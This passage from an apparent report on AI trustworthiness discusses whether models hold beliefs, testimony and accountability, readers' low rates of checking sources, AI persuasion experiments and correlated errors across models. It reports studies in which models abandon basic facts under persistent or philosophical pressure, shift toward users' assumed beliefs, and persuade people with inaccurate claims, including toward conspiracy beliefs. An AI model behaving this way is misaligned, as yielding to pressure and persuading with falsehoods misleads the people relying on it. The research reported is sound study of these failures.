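ln[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = *α* + *β* ln[*z*/(1 − *z*)].

Here *α* and *β* are constants for that decision, and *β* is positive, so a stronger belief always makes a "yes" more likely. They estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others.

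A bet that wins *r* points if a claim is true and loses one point if it is false is worth taking when the probability of the claim exceeds 1/(*r* + 1). To be consistent, a model that gives a claim a 25 per cent chance should accept a bet that wins four points, since its expected score is 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 = 0.25, and refuse one that wins two, since its expected score is 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 = −0.25. We would not expect a model to follow this pattern if its stated probabilities had nothing to do with its choices.

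The most capable models were highly consistent. Predictions of their answers ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and using two hidden numbers instead of one did not improve the predictions. Their answer to a single question about probability contained over 90 per cent of the predictive information in all the other answers. Weaker models were much less predictable and tended to need a higher probability before acting when the same decision took the form of a bet.

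This is good evidence that a capable model's words and choices are consistent with each other, at least in these tasks. As Smolin and Wilder acknowledge, a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models have beliefs. The decisions were only answers to further prompts, with nothing at stake for the model. A model could also be consistently wrong, stating that the wall is visible, betting on it and planning an astronaut's photographs around it.

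The results also raise the question of what holds the belief. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times before giving a probability. About half the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to produce first. Two visitors who ask the same assistant about the wall may therefore get answers that reflect different degrees of belief. The guide can also change his mind, but he usually remembers what he thought an hour ago.

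### The guide and the assistant compared

The guide could have checked the claim by searching on his phone or doing the arithmetic. The assistant could have done the same if it had web search or room to reason, but without either it could only produce a stored answer. The guide chose not to check, or never thought of it, whereas the company that built the assistant decided how much checking it does by default. The inability to check is a limitation of a particular product, not of language models in general.

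It is harder to say whether either of them would act on the claim. Almost nothing a guide does depends on what is visible from the Moon, and Mercier has argued that people profess many beliefs that never affect their behaviour. Offering the guide a bet might reveal whether he means it. A researcher could ask the assistant how wide a road would have to be for an astronaut on the Moon to see it. If the assistant works out that the answer is many kilometres, the caption did not reflect what it can infer about the subject. The guide might also see the problem at once if asked the same question. In that case, both would have repeated a sentence without connecting it to what they know.

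The clearest difference between the guide and the assistant is in memory rather than sincerity. A guide who is shown the calculation may be embarrassed and defend his story, or he may accept the correction and stop telling it. The assistant will probably accept the correction too, but it will normally lose it when the conversation ends, so the next visitor who asks for a caption may get the old claim.

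A quick retraction is also poor evidence that a model responds to reasons. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* reports that every model tested reversed or suspended basic commitments, including the shape of the Earth and the sum of two and two, when persistent questioners offered no specific evidence against them. Some older models gave way after appeals to friendship or trust. Newer ones resisted these appeals for longer but were vulnerable to philosophical arguments. They conceded that they had only their training data to go on and then backed away from the fact itself on that basis, whereas a person who cannot answer a sceptic can still insist that two and two make four.

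The test was demanding because it counted suspending judgement as giving way, and one failure in five runs was enough to fail. The researchers did not put people through the same conversations, so the contrast with human stubbornness is only an expectation. A fair comparison would show the guide and the assistant the calculation on one occasion and merely insist on another, since whoever retracts only after the calculation is responding to evidence.

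The guide can also be held responsible for what he said. He can apologise, refund the visitor or lose her trust, and he knows this when he speaks. An assistant can produce an apology, but it loses nothing by being wrong and has no reputation of its own to protect. Whether this difference matters depends on why the visitor believed each of them.

### Telling and indicating

When a guide tells a visitor something, he normally does more than give her evidence. According to the assurance view of testimony, a speaker who tells people something invites them to rely on his word and takes responsibility for its being true. If he is wrong through carelessness, they have a complaint against him. A thermometer's reading is evidence of the temperature because it depends on the temperature, but it comes with no such assurance. Someone misled by a faulty thermometer can complain to the manufacturer, but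 has no complaint against the thermometer itself.

There is a good case for treating a model's output as an instrument reading. Even if a capable model has beliefs in an undemanding sense, giving one's word also requires being able to take responsibility for it, which a model cannot do. Bender and colleagues make a related point about programs that steer a model's output toward a particular style or topic. They suggest distinguishing such steering from real communicative intent by asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces.

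Yet a language model is an odd instrument. A thermometer responds to one quantity, whatever reading its owner says she expected, but an assistant's answer may depend on the wording of the question, what the user seems to believe and the random choice of tokens. An assistant can also give reasons. If it sets out the arithmetic about the Moon, the visitor can check each step herself instead of relying on a reading or on someone's word.

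An encyclopaedia passes on the testimony of its contributors, and its editors vouch for it. A model's sentence is harder to treat as testimony from the people who wrote its training text. The model blends the words of many writers, including some who were joking or quoting a myth to refute it, and none of them vouched for the result. If the model gives a quotation with a working reference, though, a reader can rely on the quoted author's word, and the model has only helped her find it.

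An organisation can also vouch for a chatbot's answers. An airline that puts a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions invites them to rely on the answers, and in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* the tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had said. The position is less clear when the maker of a general assistant advertises how much it knows, which invites people to rely on its answers, but also warns that they may be wrong.

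The assurance view has its own difficulty, because giving one's word does not make a claim more likely to be true, and fraudsters give their word too. Assurance helps mainly because people who may have to answer for a mistake have a reason to avoid it, as Sperber argued when he attributed speakers' honesty to their listeners' vigilance. A model has no such reason, but the company that sells it may. The threat of complaints can make an assistant more reliable, but only through the people who train and test it.

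### Reliability and blame

The guide and the assistant made the same kind of error in one respect, because each repeated a familiar sentence without comparing it with anything else. Whether the assistant believed the sentence or meant to inform anyone doesn't affect how likely its next answer is to be right. If each has answered 90 out of 100 similar questions correctly, the visitor has equal reason to accept the next answer from either.

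How the guide and the assistant go wrong does matter, because it determines where that record applies. Suppose 20 of the assistant's 100 questions took some popular myth for granted, and all ten of its errors were on those 20. It is then right every time on ordinary questions and half the time on questions like the visitor's. The guide's ten errors may all be stories he heard from one older colleague. Whether models are stochastic parrots matters for the same reason. If a model only follows patterns in text, it should fail when the right answer departs from the usual wording, and Hanson's exam questions can test for that. Reliability also depends on whether a person or model can check a claim, whether they respond to evidence or to pressure, and whether corrections last. Researchers can measure all of these without first deciding whether models have minds.

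Intention and the capacity to care about the truth matter for blame. The guide is at fault if he had good reason to check and could easily have done so, though a casual remark about the Moon is a small fault. Nobody has grounds to resent the assistant, so a complaint about the caption has to go to a person or a company, such as a developer who knew that the model accepted false assumptions and released it without a warning. If the visitor runs a museum and prints the caption beside her photograph, she is vouching for it herself.

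## How far should a reader trust AI-generated text?

Readers of AI-generated text seldom check it against its sources. They judge it largely by how plausible it sounds, which is a poor guide to whether it is true. Comparing answers from several models helps somewhat, but models make many of the same mistakes.

### How often readers open the sources

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) studied 900 American adults who installed software that recorded their web browsing in March 2025. About 18 per cent of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a generated summary above the ordinary results. When a summary appeared, people clicked a source cited in it on only 1 per cent of visits and an ordinary result on 8 per cent, compared with 15 per cent when there was no summary. They stopped browsing after 26 per cent of visits with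 a summary and 16 per cent of visits without one.

Google tends to show summaries for longer queries and questions, and a short answer may be enough for these. The differences in clicking and stopping remained after the researchers allowed for the form of the query, but people who saw summaries may still have been looking for different things from people who didn't. The 1 per cent figure may be slightly low, because the researchers counted only the first three cited links and collected the summaries in April, when some may already have changed.

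People describe themselves as more careful than this. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), an international survey, 33 per cent of those who had seen AI search answers said they always or often clicked the links. If a third of people clicked a link on half their visits and everyone else never did, about one visit in six would lead to a click. The surveyed countries and the American panel may differ, but probably not by that much. In the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), the researcher Amy Ross Arguedas warns that survey respondents may misremember what they do or give the answer that sounds better.

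The institute's 2026 survey also shows how easy such figures are to misread. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, reports that 42 per cent of people who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* gives 4 per cent, seemingly for the same users. Ross Arguedas explains that the 4 per cent refers to all respondents, only 10 per cent of whom had used a chatbot for news in the past week. The figures are consistent, since 42 per cent of 10 per cent is about 4 per cent.

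Readers seldom open sources even when their task is to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine chatbots. The students used ChatGPT's references most, but their click rate was still only about 12 per cent. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, even for systems with poor references. Twelve students are too few to rank the chatbots, but other studies also find little checking. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) compared several ways of displaying sources and found that, with each one, people opened the full text less than once per round of the task. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found average click rates of 3.8 to 5.5 per cent on one tool's reports.

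Some researchers also admit to using references they haven't checked. In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 13 of the 75 respondents who used AI said they had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them, and 39 of 94 respondents said they copied references without checking them. These are self-reports, so the true shares may be higher. Scholars copied references long before chatbots existed, but a chatbot can also supply a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. Of the 75 AI users, 31 said they came across invented references often or very often.

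### Whether readers can recognise a wrong answer

Readers could skip the sources more safely if they could recognise wrong answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well 301 people in the United States could judge a model's accuracy. Each participant saw a model's answers to 40 questions, usually with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The answers came from three older models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, which were right on 50 to 63 per cent of the selected questions.

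If we pick one correct answer and one wrong answer at random, a participant who was guessing would have rated the correct one higher half the time. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations did so about 59 or 60 per cent of the time. The models' internal probabilities ranked the pair correctly 75 to 78 per cent of the time. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but most of it did not reach the reader.

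In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. An explanation might begin "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", regardless of the model's internal probability. Participants gave higher ratings to confident wording and to longer explanations. The length didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones, since they ranked pairs correctly 54 per cent of the time with long explanations and 57 per cent with only a statement of confidence.

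Participants could not look anything up, and most lacked specialist knowledge, so an expert or a reader with a search engine should do better. Distrust alone did not help them. When they picked a different answer from the model's on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 per cent of those questions.

Steyvers and colleagues also looked at only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In that subset, people's estimates were more accurate and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Developers could therefore reduce overtrust by making assistants express doubt when the model's internal confidence is low. Until they do, a reader should give little weight to a confident tone.

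Many people say they distrust chatbots in general. Press Gazette reports that a fifth of respondents worldwide trust chatbot answers, but only 6 per cent do in the UK. Trust is higher among users, at 44 per cent for news, according to The Decoder. Trusting people may be more likely to start using chatbots, or people may come to trust them through use, but a survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

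### How chatbots change people's minds

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Conversations in the first two experiments typically lasted about 14 minutes. Persuaders drawn from the general public could win £10, and the other human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

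| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

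Accuracy mattered much less. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims for 75 per cent. Thirteen groups are not many, but participants' reports are consistent with this. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had made things up. Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Nobody randomly assigned the false claims, so they may have differed from the true ones in other ways. Still, feeling persuaded or well informed is poor evidence that the information was right.

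Most of the change in opinion had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI was also instructed to persuade, which an ordinary assistant usually isn't. And changing one's mind about a policy after hearing new arguments isn't necessarily a mistake.

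Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that personalised conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts* (2026) investigated why, using the AI's messages and participants' accounts of what had affected them. Belief fell more when the AI argued from facts, while empathy, storytelling and rapport did not explain the larger reductions. This suggests that people who believe conspiracy theories respond to relevant evidence, contrary to the view that argument can't change their minds.

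Hackenburg and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. If people respond to what looks like evidence and can't tell whether it is accurate, a chatbot can persuade them of true or false claims. Which claims they come to believe then depends mostly on what the chatbot's developers trained it to say and what its operators told it to argue.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

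A reader who doubts one chatbot might ask two more. Suppose that three models each answer 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and that their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 and all wrong with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. When they agree, the chance that they are right is

0.729 / (0.729 + 0.001) ≈ 99.9%.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of the questions carry a popular misconception that all three models share. Each model is still right 90 per cent of the time overall, so its error rate *e* on the other questions must satisfy 0.05 + 0.95*e* = 0.10. This gives *e* = 1/19, or about 5.3 per cent. If those remaining errors are independent, then

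all right: 0.95 × (18/19)³ ≈ 0.808

all wrong: 0.05 + 0.95 × (1/19)³ ≈ 0.050

chance of being right when they agree: 0.808 / (0.808 + 0.050) ≈ 94%.

Each model is as accurate as before, but a unanimous answer is now wrong about 6 per cent of the time instead of 0.14 per cent. For the parent considering a £500 course based on the ten-per-cent claim, a conclusive check would be worth about 70 pence if the models' errors were independent, but the shared misconception raises its value to about £29.

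Asking more models makes a unanimous answer less reliable in this example. Ten models all give the right answer to only about 55 per cent of questions, because at least one often slips, but they still all fail on the 5 per cent, so their unanimous answers are right only 92 per cent of the time. A majority vote avoids this decline but can't be right on more than 95 per cent of the questions, however many models vote. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses the term "shared-error floor" for the chance that every model gives the same wrong answer, since no measure of agreement can detect those errors. It also finds that a panel of different models becomes more accurate as its members' errors become less correlated.

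Measurements on real models suggest that the worked example is not too pessimistic. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better in 400 cases. The models were 91 to 93 per cent accurate, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.56, compared with 0.47 in the worked example, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the models always err on the same cases. On this test, models from different companies shared errors about as much as three models from Google did, so switching to another company's chatbot may provide little independence.

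The strongest models may be so alike because they learn from much of the same text, but Hossain and colleagues did not identify the cause. One kind of preference training did not produce the same effect in smaller models. Errors in the answer key can also look like mistakes that all the models share.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more models, testing 71 on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models in that study scored 84.3 per cent, below the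 best single model's 90.5, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent judges a panel of models is worth. If *k* models have an average error correlation *r*, the effective number is

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*].

For nine models with a correlation of 0.39, this gives the equivalent of about 2.2 independent judges. The models classified whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. When all nine agreed, they matched the key 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 99.99 per cent for independent judges of the same quality. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed.

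Agreement among models still has some value. Kohli's models were individually right about 68 per cent of the time, so a unanimous answer was much more likely to be right than one from a typical model. Disagreement is also useful because it shows a reader what to check further.

Asking the same model again is a weaker test than asking a different one, because a model tends to repeat its errors. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), eight candidate answers to the same medical question often agreed. When all eight agreed, the answer was wrong 13 to 22 per cent of the time on three sets of questions and 79 per cent of the time on a much harder set.

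### Useful ways to check

The easiest precaution is to ask neutral questions, because models often build on a user's false assumption or shift toward what the user seems to believe. For example, "How much of the brain do people use?" is a safer question than a request for exercises to unlock the unused 90% of the brain. A reader who already has an opinion can ask again in a new conversation, wording the question to favor the opposite view. If the answer changes to match the wording, it supports neither view.

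Links help readers only if they open them. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that models told to cite sources cited at least one web page in 85 to 98 per cent of their answers, but how often a model cited sources did not predict its accuracy. Asking for sources doesn't improve them much. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), adding "List your Sources" to questions about mental health raised the average number of citations from 16.6 to 19.9, with ChatGPT accounting for most of the increase, but hardly changed the kinds of source the systems used.

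A reader who opens a source should look for the specific claim, with the same figure and degree of certainty. A page may discuss the right subject without supporting the sentence that cites it, as Greenberg's β amyloid papers showed.

The next step is to find out where the source got its information. Five websites that quote the same press release count as one source, but a model may give the claim more weight for each copy. Tracing the references is slow, but it can settle the question, as it did with the decimal-point story about spinach. When there isn't time for that, the reader can at least ask who could have known the claim first.

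Asking a model "Are you sure?" is less useful than looking for evidence against its answer. In *Unanimously Wrong*, an instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. When given counter-evidence from a search, the models abandoned 14 to 26.5 per cent of the wrong unanimous answers and 3.3 to 5.5 per cent of the right ones.

A change of answer is still only a reason to investigate. Suppose that 134 of 1,000 unanimous answers are wrong, close to the rate on the easiest of the three sets, and that counter-evidence overturns 20 per cent of the wrong answers and 4 per cent of the right ones. It then overturns about 27 wrong answers and 35 right ones. More than half of the changes are for the worse because there were so many more right answers. But about 44 per cent of the answers that change were originally wrong, compared with 13 per cent of the whole group, so they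 are good ones to check.

Readers can't check everything, so they should concentrate on subjects where shared errors are likely. Suppose 20 per cent of the questions put to the three models in the worked example carried a shared misconception. If the models did as well as before on the rest, their unanimous answers would be right only 77 per cent of the time. A claim that everyone repeats and nobody can source deserves more suspicion than an obscure one that only a specialist would mention. Recent or thinly documented subjects also need more care, because few people have had the chance to publish a correction. The invented disease bixonimania was both recent and thinly documented.

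### Compared with the reader's other sources

Trust in AI-generated text is easiest to justify when many careful people have written about the subject and the facts are settled. Current models usually reject famous misconceptions when asked about them directly, so a reader who asks whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon can reasonably accept a plain answer. Trust is also reasonable when the reader can check the result, for example by following each step of a calculation, or when a mistake would do almost no harm. It is less reasonable when the same model advises on a new medical treatment or explains an explosion that happened yesterday, even if the answer sounds like the ones it gives on settled subjects.

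A chatbot that makes mistakes may still be much better than the alternative for someone who would otherwise rely on a guess or a friend's half-remembered article. The comparison depends partly on the product, as NPR found when it tested chatbots and AI summaries against ordinary search engines. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about persuasion, since much political advocacy is already selective or misleading. In their experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others far less so.

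The alternatives also depend on where the reader lives. About a third of people who use chatbots for news told the Reuters Institute that they use them to evaluate news sources. This use ranked higher in places such as Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom or trust in news tends to be lower. Readers there may have good reason to want a second opinion on the local press. But the chatbot may have been trained on that press's reporting, and NewsGuard has found that chatbots do worse in some languages than in English.

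A comparison of chatbots and web pages should include how much the reader checks each source. Suppose a chatbot is right 90 per cent of the time and the web pages a reader would find for herself are right 85 per cent of the time. She checks half of what she reads on the web pages but only 1 per cent of the chatbot's answers, and she always catches an error when she checks a false claim. She then accepts a false claim 7.5 per cent of the time from the web pages and 9.9 per cent of the time from the chatbot. She would have to check a quarter of the chatbot's answers to do as well with it as with the web pages.
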